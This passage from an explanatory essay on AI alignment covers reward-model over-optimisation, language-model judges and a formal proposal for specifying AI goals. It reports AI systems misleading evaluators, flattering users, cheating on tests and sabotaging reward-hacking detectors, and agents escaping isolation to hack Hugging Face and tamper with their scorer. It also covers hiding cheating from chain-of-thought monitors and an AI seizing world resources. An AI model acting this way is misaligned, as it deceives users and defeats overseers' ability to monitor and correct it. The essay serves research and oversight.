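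Five large reward models also take five times as much computing as one. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three output layers reached about the same gold scores as three separate reward models.

Another defence is to keep collecting labels on the answers the model currently gives. Gao and colleagues considered training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, their formula implies that the final true score rises by βd log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds then adds the same amount, so the benefit per round shrinks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

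### The KL penalty and heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty is the most common defence, and the evidence for it is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early. Training settled closer to the starting model, but at any given distance from that model the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this may depend on their training settings.

Kwa and colleagues, whose theorems on heavy-tailed errors were mentioned in the discussion of the vault, prove that the penalty can fail altogether. Suppose the reward model makes rare but gigantic errors, so that under the starting model the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². A new model could answer exactly as before 99% of the time and, in the remaining 1%, give an answer that scores above 1,000, which the starting model does once in a million tries. This raises the average reward by at least about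 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. If the new model instead gives answers that score above a million, but only once in 100,000 answers, the average reward rises by at least as much and the KL divergence falls to 0.00015. The scores can keep getting higher and the answers rarer, so however severe the penalty, some model gets a huge average reward while staying almost identical to the starting model. Since nearly all its answers are the same as before, they are on average no better.

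If the errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. In that case, relaxing the penalty raises the expected true value without limit, just as raising the score threshold did.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, are heavy-tailed or light-tailed. On 16,000 answers written by the chatbot Llama 2, the larger model's scores followed roughly a bell curve. Its scores on strings of random words were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for text with an extreme score. The best they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. So the catastrophe doesn't seem to threaten these two models. However, light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors, and the reassuring theorem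 again assumes that errors are independent of true value. Capping the reward removes this particular failure, but a capped reward model can still give high scores to the wrong answers.

### How robust reward models are now

Most published scores for reward models measure how often the model picks the better answer from a fixed set. The widely used RewardBench has two answers in each set. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test built from new human prompts, and models scored about 20 points lower on it. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases, most with one good answer and three bad ones. Guessing gets 25% on those cases instead of 50%, which may account for part of the drop.

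A reward model that scores well on such a test may still be a poor target for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models of the time, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues report that scores on their newer test correlate highly with later performance, so better benchmarks do help. But the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that fitting existing labels isn't enough, because the reward model must also be reliable in whatever region the optimiser searches for high scores. A fixed set of answers contains few examples from that region.

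When researchers do apply that pressure, they still find failures. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examines process reward models, which score each step of reasoning instead of the finished answer. Language models trained against them reached nearly perfect scores while the accuracy of their answers stagnated, and a measurable part of the gain in score came from changes in style. *CriticHack* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics, citing work by Liang and colleagues. *RoboReward*, a general-purpose reward model that judges robots from video, sometimes gave credit when the robot had handled the wrong object, and this affected robots that learned from its scores.

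Reward models have improved since 2022, and Aouad and colleagues' results suggest that more comparisons continue to help. None of the work from 2025 and 2026 shows a reward model that a developer can safely optimise without limit.

### Answers that win people over

All of this treats human judgement, or a gold model standing in for it, as the standard. A language model might also learn to give wrong answers that people themselves approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with paid evaluators on two tasks with known answers.

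In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the story, had three minutes to judge the model's choice. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues trained one story model with a reward model based on human judgements of the same task, and another with a general reward model based on users' choices between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest available tests, because a trial run had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

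| Training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The models trained on the story task invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and stuck to one side of the question instead of contradicting themselves. The trained programming model wrote tangled code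 that was hard to read. In one case its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

These numbers need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the stories off so early that some 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument. Under those conditions, a model can't learn to be right or lose reward for being wrong, so it can only learn to sound persuasive. In programming, the cut-off removed part of roughly a third of the prompts.

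Chandna and colleagues repaired one setting, the stories with the general reward model. They supplied the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings.

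The evaluators in the original study did have the story, so those models still misled people who could have checked. The critique undermines the claim that this came from ordinary RLHF. The story experiments are better read as a test of a judge that cannot see the evidence, and they suggest that arguments optimised for such a judge also persuade people who can see it but are short of time. Wen and colleagues' own control supports this reading, since models trained on the true answers misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and mention that this has happened in products.

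The best-documented product case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update made the model try to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

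The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included using fresher data and the model's memory of past conversations. OpenAI gives no measurements that separate their effect from that of the ratings.

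OpenAI's pre-release checks also failed to stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward signal had already trained the model to be liked. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release on its testers' judgement "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

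## Language models as judges in training and evaluation

A reward model returns a number without a reason, and to change what it rewards, developers have to collect new comparisons and retrain it. A general-purpose language model can judge from written instructions instead. The developer gives it the user's request, one or more answers and a standard to apply, and it writes a verdict.

### From a constitution to a rubric

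*Constitutional AI* (2022) brought this kind of judging into the training of chatbots. Researchers at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using those principles, then trained on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a model was given one of the principles and two answers to the same request, and picked the answer that fitted the principle better. These choices replaced human labels for harmfulness, though people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. A reward model learned from both, so the language model's choices affected the training only through that reward model.

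The researchers wanted to find out how far AI systems could help supervise other AI systems. They also wanted a harmless assistant that would explain its objections to a request instead of evading it, and principles that anyone could read. Finally, they wanted to save time by making it possible to change the objective without collecting a new round of human labels.

Many developers now have a language model grade answers during training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main formats. A pointwise judge grades each answer, in this paper with a whole number from 0 to 9. To get a finer signal, Liu and colleagues average the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 produces a reward of 7.4. A pairwise judge compares two answers, and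 an answer's reward is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the group's size (eight answers make 28 pairs), and training with a pairwise judge took Liu and colleagues about six times as long.

Developers often add a rubric, a list of criteria for one request. A rubric for a medical question might give 3 points for advising the patient to seek emergency care, 2 for naming the likely cause and 1 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 4 points out of 6. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Writing this reasoning uses at least as much computing as the model being trained.

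Such judges matter most where no program can check the result. A developer can run code or compare a sum with the known answer, but nothing similar exists for an essay or a piece of advice. OpenAI also uses them in reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes OpenAI's graders as language models that read transcripts of a model's work and produce scores that feed into its reward. (CoT is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes on the way to its answer.)

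### What a written standard adds

According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the advantages of language-model judges are that they can evaluate far more answers than people can and that they explain their scores. In this early study, GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

Reasoning and further training both raise a judge model's agreement with a larger model. Liu and colleagues tested pairwise judges built on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and measured how often they picked the answer that a larger language model preferred. Before further training, the model did so 79.8% of the time without reasoning and 85.0% with it. After training on examples of good verdicts, the figures were 90.0% and 94.8%. These percentages don't show how often either model is correct.

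Even with a written standard, the judge reads text written by the system it is judging, so an optimiser can shape almost everything the judge sees. Researchers have found that language-model judges can respond to features of an answer unrelated to its quality, including text aimed at the judge instead of the user. Such a bias distorts rankings in evaluation and can do more harm in training, because the model learns to produce whatever the bias favours. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that biases may be amplified and passed on in this way.

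### Training against a language-model judge

Liu and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that Gao and colleagues had run on reward models, but with language models as judges. The gold judge, whose grades were treated as the truth, was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It graded a large set of answers, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its grades. Some learned to output a grade directly, while others learned to reason first, by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded grades close to the gold judge's. The researchers then trained three small chat models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge grade the results.

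By the end of training, most of the chat models got close to the maximum grade from the judge they had trained against. When that judge didn't reason, the gold judge's grades rose and then fell, as they do with ordinary reward models. Larger training judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. With reasoning judges, the gold judge's grades kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

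Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the most successful chat model, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, had stopped doing what users asked, so the result no longer looked like a cure for over-optimisation. The model had learned to write text that language models graded highly but that was useless to the user, and did so consistently across the 100 or so examples they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the judge still failed to detect it.

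The same text also earned high scores from a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a baseline model. In creative writing, the Llama model scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, both far more capable models. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama model, trained against a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 86.2%, almost level with o3. The chat models built on Qwen didn't do as well.

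The researchers' own reading was the only remaining measure of true quality in the experiment. Anyone who looked only at the gold grades and the public benchmark would have concluded that a small model had nearly caught up with the best systems of 2025.

Measuring the judges' accuracy on fixed answers would not have revealed the problem in advance either. The table shows their agreement with the gold judge before any chat model trained against them, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

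| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold grades during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grade only, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Grade only, 14 billion parameters, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, without the gold judge's reasoning to imitate | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
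| Reasoning, 8 billion, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The chat models over-optimised against the judge with rubrics even though it had the highest agreement of the five. Two reasoning judges with agreement of 86.0 and 85.9 led to opposite results. Chat models trained against a judge that reasoned for about 40 tokens (word fragments) over-optimised more severely than those trained against one that used about 200, and those trained against a judge that used nearly 1,000 got the best gold grades.

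It isn't clear why imitating the gold judge's reasoning made such a difference. The small judges may have copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the same tricks fooled both. Or they may have been good enough to catch the easy tricks, leaving only those that work on almost any language model. GPT-4.1's high scores favour the second explanation, since the small judges never learned from GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, and models from the same company may share weaknesses.

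### Judges that share the writer's mistakes

A judge is most useful when it catches errors that the model misses. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and its judge misses one error in ten at random. Then 1% of all answers are wrong but approved. If half of the model's errors instead come from misconceptions that the judge shares, the judge misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, and the share of answers that are wrong but approved rises to 5.5%. The judge also approves more answers, so a developer who took a higher approval rate as a sign of quality would prefer the worse judge.

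*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves, using 9 judges and 39 models. The researchers measured how similar each model was to each judge on multiple-choice questions with known answers, then had the judges score the models' free-form answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them more. The known answers let the researchers compare these scores with the models' actual accuracy. Public rankings often leave out the judge's own answers to avoid favouritism, but a different model that makes similar mistakes still has an advantage. The paper also reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which would make the problem worse over time.

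Judges can also prefer the outputs of models from their own family and of models trained on the judges' outputs, according to work by Wataoka and colleagues cited in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026). Two models may agree because each reached the correct answer by reasoning, because both were trained on the test questions, or because a shared training process gave them the same tendencies. Agreement alone can't distinguish between these cases, so a developer needs to look at the errors, and in particular at whether the two models get the same questions wrong more often than chance would predict.

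Eisenstein and colleagues found the same problem in ensembles of reward models when every member made the same mistake. The problem may be harder to avoid with language-model judges, because a company's most convenient judge is often another version of the model it is training.

### When cheating pays

A model that learns to exploit its judge can also start to misbehave in ways unrelated to the judge. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic training tasks that they knew were open to cheating. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour. In one test, the model worked on code for detecting reward hacking and tried to weaken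 that code in 12% of cases, although nobody had trained it to do so.

When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. They think a model that cheats against instructions learns to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general, and that permission prevents this. They set up the experiment to make cheating likely, so it shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but gives little evidence of how often models learn to cheat in ordinary training.

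Training may also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that this is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward function, so more reinforcement learning should lead models to do it more. It cites Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who found that reasoning about the grader increased over a training run for OpenAI's o3.

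Cheating also makes a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, found this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out as cheating, and it detected this more often than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up.

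| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Depending on how cheating attempts are counted, the estimate for the same model on the same tasks varies by a factor of about 24. Counting an attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and discarding it left METR without data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and on the general trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also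 notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. METR (2026) investigated the break-in with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published its report in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart found a way to communicate. According to Redwood Research, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face.

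Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within hours the agents had a way to get the answers without doing the tasks. They kept going because they expected the automatic scorer to reject an answer if it detected cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials and shared computing resources. Agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

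Hundreds of agents that already had the answers within reach attacked an outside company because they wrongly believed the scorer would apply a particular check to them. The mistake was understandable. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader points out that the benchmark's public code includes such a check.

The tasks themselves may have contributed to the incident. Another LessWrong reader cites the investigators' estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym can't be broken into in the intended way, so cheating is the only way to pass those tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from the hardest 22%, and describes the incident as an extended form of reward hacking.

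The evidence about motives comes from the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts covering a single week. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down. They needed language models to read so much text, and mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself responsible for about 5% of the activity. According to a footnote in the report, quoted on LessWrong, one of these reading agents summarised an episode without making clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second reading agent, asked to check the summary, replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators found no sign that either had done this on purpose. This is only one anecdote, but it is what one would expect if a judge shares the blind spots of the model it judges.

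### Keeping the chain of thought from the grader

The investigators could study the agents' motives only because the agents had written them down, and developers have a strong interest in making sure agents continue to do so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model whose chain of thought includes its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one whose chain of thought omits it.

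Suppose an automated grader reads a model's chain of thought, finds a plan to cheat and gives a low score. The model can then improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. If the grader can't detect the cheating from the answer alone, both avoid the penalty, but only the second keeps the reward that cheating brings. Training could therefore produce a model that still cheats but whose reasoning looks harmless, and its developers would lose their best warning of the cheating.

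In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally shown graders chains of thought in some of its training, which broke its own rule. Its tests made it less concerned about these incidents, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough training pressure on chains of thought would make them less useful for monitoring, and it kept its policy of avoiding such pressure.

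In June, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because a company that notices and reports such behaviour would probably notice worse behaviour too. It gave OpenAI credit for not training against the chain of thought, and warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might simply have learned to hide them.

Some people think the rule is too broad. One LessWrong commenter argues that the danger comes from penalising cheating while still rewarding completed tasks, since that combination favours hidden cheating. A separate training phase that rewarded only readable reasoning would not create this conflict.

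OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of initial guidelines, on 28 September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it. They also recommend adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. A grader that can't see the reasoning has to detect such attempts from the model's actions and answers, and it will sometimes reward cheating that the reasoning describes openly. The guidelines therefore also call for a separate live monitoring system that can alert a person on call and pause the run.

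## One simulated person with unlimited computing time

A language-model judge runs on a computer that a capable AI might break into, and it reads text that the AI has written. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) describes a judge with neither weakness, because it exists only as a mathematical definition. The judge is a simulated person whose computer has unlimited time and memory, and the AI's goal is to raise the number that this person eventually outputs. Christiano published the proposal on his blog nine years before he and his colleagues wrote about the vault. The main objections come from the online discussion that followed the blog post.

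### From a brain scan to a number

The designers first collect detailed data, such as scans, from one real person's brain. They then define H, a model of that person, as the simplest model that explains the data. In principle, they could find it by trying every possible program, starting with the shortest, until one reproduced the data. A program that merely stored the data would also reproduce it, but would be about as long as the data. The designers hope that a shorter program would have to capture how the brain works, and so would also predict what the person would do in situations that nobody recorded. Christiano (2011) had already warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* that the simplest description might cover the whole universe, or someone simulating the person, instead of the person alone.

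The definition then connects H to an idealised computer, T. T could be a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, or a version of Python with unlimited memory. T has no aims and runs only what the person types, so any danger comes from the programs the person writes. This answers one reader's worry that such a powerful machine would itself have to be friendly, since it might alter the person to make something easier to explain.

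A careless person could still hang the computer by running a program that never ends. A time limit of, say, a million years would prevent this, but Christiano wanted the person to be able to run programs of any length eventually. No general method can tell a very long-running program from one that never ends, so he accepted an incomplete safeguard. A commenter suggested giving T an imaginary component that solves this problem, though this would make the definition harder for the AI to reason about.

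When the person finishes thinking, they output a number, U, which the AI tries to maximize. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, describes the output as a value function, which would score possible worlds. Christiano's single number is stranger, because no action can change the result of a fixed calculation.

The simulated person can nevertheless make the number depend on what the AI does. With unlimited computing, they can simulate the AI and its surroundings, then output 0.9 if it treats people well and 0.1 if it doesn't. The real AI runs the same program as the simulated one, so its choice of how to behave also determines how the simulated AI behaves, and therefore the number. Christiano had in mind an AI that uses updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of every copy of its program. The person could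 use the number to control such an AI in detail, for example by rewarding it for replacing itself with a different kind of agent.

Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without caveats or restrictions. He didn't think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but most goals simple enough to define exactly don't meet even the "not terrible" standard. For instance, an AI whose goal was to have as many diamonds in vaults as possible would have a reason to turn everything else into diamonds and vaults.

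He also wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. He valued the precision because it let critics make their objections concrete. He thought that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it and leave as much of the philosophy as they can to someone with more time.

### An answer the AI only has to estimate

The AI can act without anyone first running the simulation, because it needs only reasonable beliefs about U and can have those without calculating U. One critic compared the plan to building a city on the moon and giving it the task of solving global warming, which would be a fair comparison if the simulation had to be run first.

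*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay critical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to compute. That limit has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits, so nobody could list the primes below it, but the prime number theorem shows that roughly one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers below it is prime.

No such theorem covers human beings, but people predict one another all the time. Christiano argues that if the AI can carry out any reasoning that people can, it will know to avoid whatever people suspect would be bad according to U, such as torturing humans. It can know this long before it knows what the simulated person would conclude about hard ethical questions.

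The AI therefore has a reason to look for errors in its estimate of U and correct them, because its goal is for U itself to be high and overestimating U doesn't help. By contrast, training a chatbot against a reward model rewards a high score even when the score is a mistake.

The optimiser's curse still applies to those estimates, and correcting for random errors won't help if the AI systematically misunderstands the person. It is also hard to specify what would count as a valid approximation to centuries of human thought. Even an exact definition of U leaves open how to build an AI that cares about it.

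### What the AI can infer from the definition

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, disputed the assumption that the AI can reason about U as well as people can. His example uses a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that is easy to calculate from a piece of data but practically impossible to turn back into that data.

Suppose the designers give the AI only a hash of the brain data, long enough that no other data would match it. They change the definition of H to start by searching for the data that produce this hash, and then continue as before. The new definition picks out the same person and the same U. People who know whose brain it was can still say that U probably counts torture as bad, but an AI that can't break the hash can't work this out from the definition.

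Nobody proposes to hash the data, but the example shows that a definition can determine the right answer without giving the AI any usable information about it. Raw brain data might be nearly as hard to interpret. Dai thought it implausible that an AI could form a usable model of a person from such data with the computing power it might have at first, even if that power was within about a factor of 100 of what a brain emulation needs.

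Christiano had allowed for an AI that couldn't do this reasoning alone. As long as it recognised that people are good at predicting other people, it could borrow their methods or ask them. Dai wasn't convinced, because he couldn't see what the AI would ask, or how anyone would answer when nobody knows how to formally define a word like "torture".

Which side is right depends on what the AI knows besides the definition. An AI that started with only mathematics would have trouble even framing the question. One that had learned about the world could find out that people wrote its goal, that they took the data from a human brain, and that people generally object to torture. Language models learn a lot about people from their training text, so this second kind of AI is easier to imagine now than it was in 2012. It would still have to connect what it knows about people with the formal definition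 of U. Christiano had doubts about whether an AI reasoning in the way he had in mind would draw the necessary conclusions. He also noted that his hope requires the process to work for the reasons its designers believe it works, since those are the reasons the AI would find.

### Acting before the answer is known

An AI that doesn't yet know what U favours has a motive to find out, and more computers would help. Several participants in the discussion feared that the AI would take over the world's resources to calculate the answer, and destroy things people value before it learned that people valued them.

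Whether the AI would do so depends on what it can guess in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acting cautiously on its present knowledge gives it an expected U of 0.6. If it instead covers the world's farmland with computers, it can learn enough to reach 0.9, but it will reach only 0.1 if U depends on the people who needed the farmland. If q is the probability that U depends on those people, taking the farmland gives an expected U of 0.9 − 0.8q, which is more than 0.6 whenever q is below 0.375. An AI that understood from the start that U comes from a human being would put q close to 1 and leave the farmland alone, but one that had only a hash, or a scan it couldn't read, might not.

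One participant replied that an AI clever enough to work out that it should take over the world could also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, was less confident. He described AIs that have a correct goal and would eventually be friendly, but would be dangerous until they learned what the goal amounts to. If the goal's definition is too complicated, such an AI might never get past the dangerous stage. Coherent Extrapolated Volition could have the same flaw. Nesov thought Christiano's scheme was especially prone to it because the AI starts without any understanding of human values.

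Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, is more optimistic about the waiting period. This later essay applies the reflection to actions instead of worlds. The score of an action a is

U′(a) = how good I would judge a to be, after an idealised process of reflection

and the AI takes the action with the highest expected score. To choose actions by how good the resulting worlds are, the designers would have to decide how the AI should assign probabilities to worlds and what it means for an action to bring one about. Scoring actions directly leaves both questions to the reflection. Christiano argues that an AI unsure of the result would behave sensibly in the meantime, as an unsure person would. Taking the farmland is itself an action that the reflecting person would judge, so the AI has to ask whether they would approve of it.

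The people reflecting would need to understand what each action leads to, but Christiano argues that they need only be as wise as the AI, because a benefit that the AI can't foresee won't affect its choice. He is less sure that a very capable AI would work by scoring actions one at a time, since it would also have to decide how to direct its own thinking. His argument also doesn't resolve Dai's difficulty, because an AI behaves sensibly under uncertainty only if it already has a rough idea of what the person would say.

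### Centuries of thought

The 2012 proposal starts with an informal example in which someone spends 100 years on a question. One reader imagined spending a lifetime in a box, deciding whether to cure a man of cancer. This prisoner might grow resentful, become mentally ill after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. Removing the parts of the brain responsible for resentment or boredom isn't realistic. Entertainment might distract the prisoner or change their values, and a prisoner who knew that the simulation would end once they answered might think mostly about death.

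Christiano replied that unlimited computing changes the situation. Early on, the person would probably build an extremely pleasant place to work. They would also create colleagues, such as copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth, and work with them to study what should be done. Another reader pointed out that the last method, simulating worlds by brute force, would include simulating horrible ones, and that no moral person would do it.

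This reply makes the early stages very demanding, because the first person has to recreate other people, organise a society that does useful research, and keep their own values from drifting throughout. One commenter thought this would be far too hard for anyone. Small decisions at the start, about the surroundings or whom to create first, could also change everything that follows. And a person who can have anything they want may never start work on the question. The commenter who raised this imagined the distraction beginning innocently, with the creation of an attractive companion.

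Unlimited time can make drift worse. If each simulated year carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently corrupting the person's values, the chance of keeping them intact would be about 90% after 100 years, 37% after 1,000 years and under 1% after 5,000. These figures are too low if the person can detect and reverse the damage. They could, for example, keep a copy of themselves from the first day and consult it before making any large change. But they would have to think of this early, while they were still the person the designers chose, and the AI would have to predict that they did.

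Christiano's general answer to drift is to let the deliberation continue until people expect it to have settled. This doesn't require anyone to know the structure of human values in advance, but it assumes that the process will settle and that the result will be good. By 2021, he and his co-authors had moved the deliberation to people living in a predicted future.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* accepts that the person's moral views might settle eventually, but doubts that the result would be independent of the designers' choices. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out of the simulation. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, also seems to be part of what makes people care about one another. Every such decision about the simulation, including how long to run it, is also an ethical decision.

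The criticism about the model is weaker if the definition selects the simplest program that fits the data, because nobody then decides by hand what to leave out. The designers still choose the person, the data and the surroundings. According to the essay, the choice of person is likely to be extremely controversial, and Yudkowsky's scheme seems preferable because it is more democratic.

Even a person who stays sane could finish with values that are slightly wrong. The essay suggests that the right utility function might stand out so clearly that anyone exploring the options would eventually recognise it, but finds this too uncertain to bet the future on. If the person settles on a similar but wrong function, even after centuries of deliberation, an AI that optimises hard for it may produce a world very unlike the one the right function would have given, which is another case of error exploitation.

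Worse errors may arise inside the simulation. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* draws its central idea from Christiano's proposal. An unconstrained search through all possible futures would eventually find some that meet the searchers' criteria but are horrible, and anyone who inspected them closely would be drawn in. A simulated person who used their computer this way would be both the optimiser and the judge, so keeping the AI out of the simulation wouldn't protect them. They could refuse to search this way if they recognised the danger before they looked.

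The person might also reach a conclusion that suits them and not us. One commenter asked what would happen if they decided that selfishness was right, or that human values were largely selfish. They might then direct the AI to serve the people in the simulation. Christiano had noticed that a person who found themselves with an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise that their situation was hypothetical. He thought that in their place he would change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

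### Control through being modelled

No signal from the AI can reach the simulated person, because a mathematical definition has no input. This rules out tampering in the ordinary sense. Dai pointed out that the AI might still influence the person if the person thinks about the AI.

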